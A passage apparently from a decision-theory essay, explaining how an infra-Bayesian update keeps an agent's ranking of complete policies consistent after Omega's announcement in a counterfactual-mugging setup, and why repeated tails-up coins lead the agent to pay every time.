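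The infra-Bayesian update seems more promising, because the agent evaluates its options again after the announcement and is guaranteed to rank them as it did originally. That could help an agent with limited powers of thought, since it can leave a decision until it arises. The guarantee holds because the constants preserve the value of the rest of the policy, so when the agent chooses between red and black, it compares the same two complete policies, with the same scores, as it could have at the start. If Omega used the same tails-up coin every week, the agent would keep counting the value of the heads branch and pay every time, which is the behaviour that made Nesov ask for something more.
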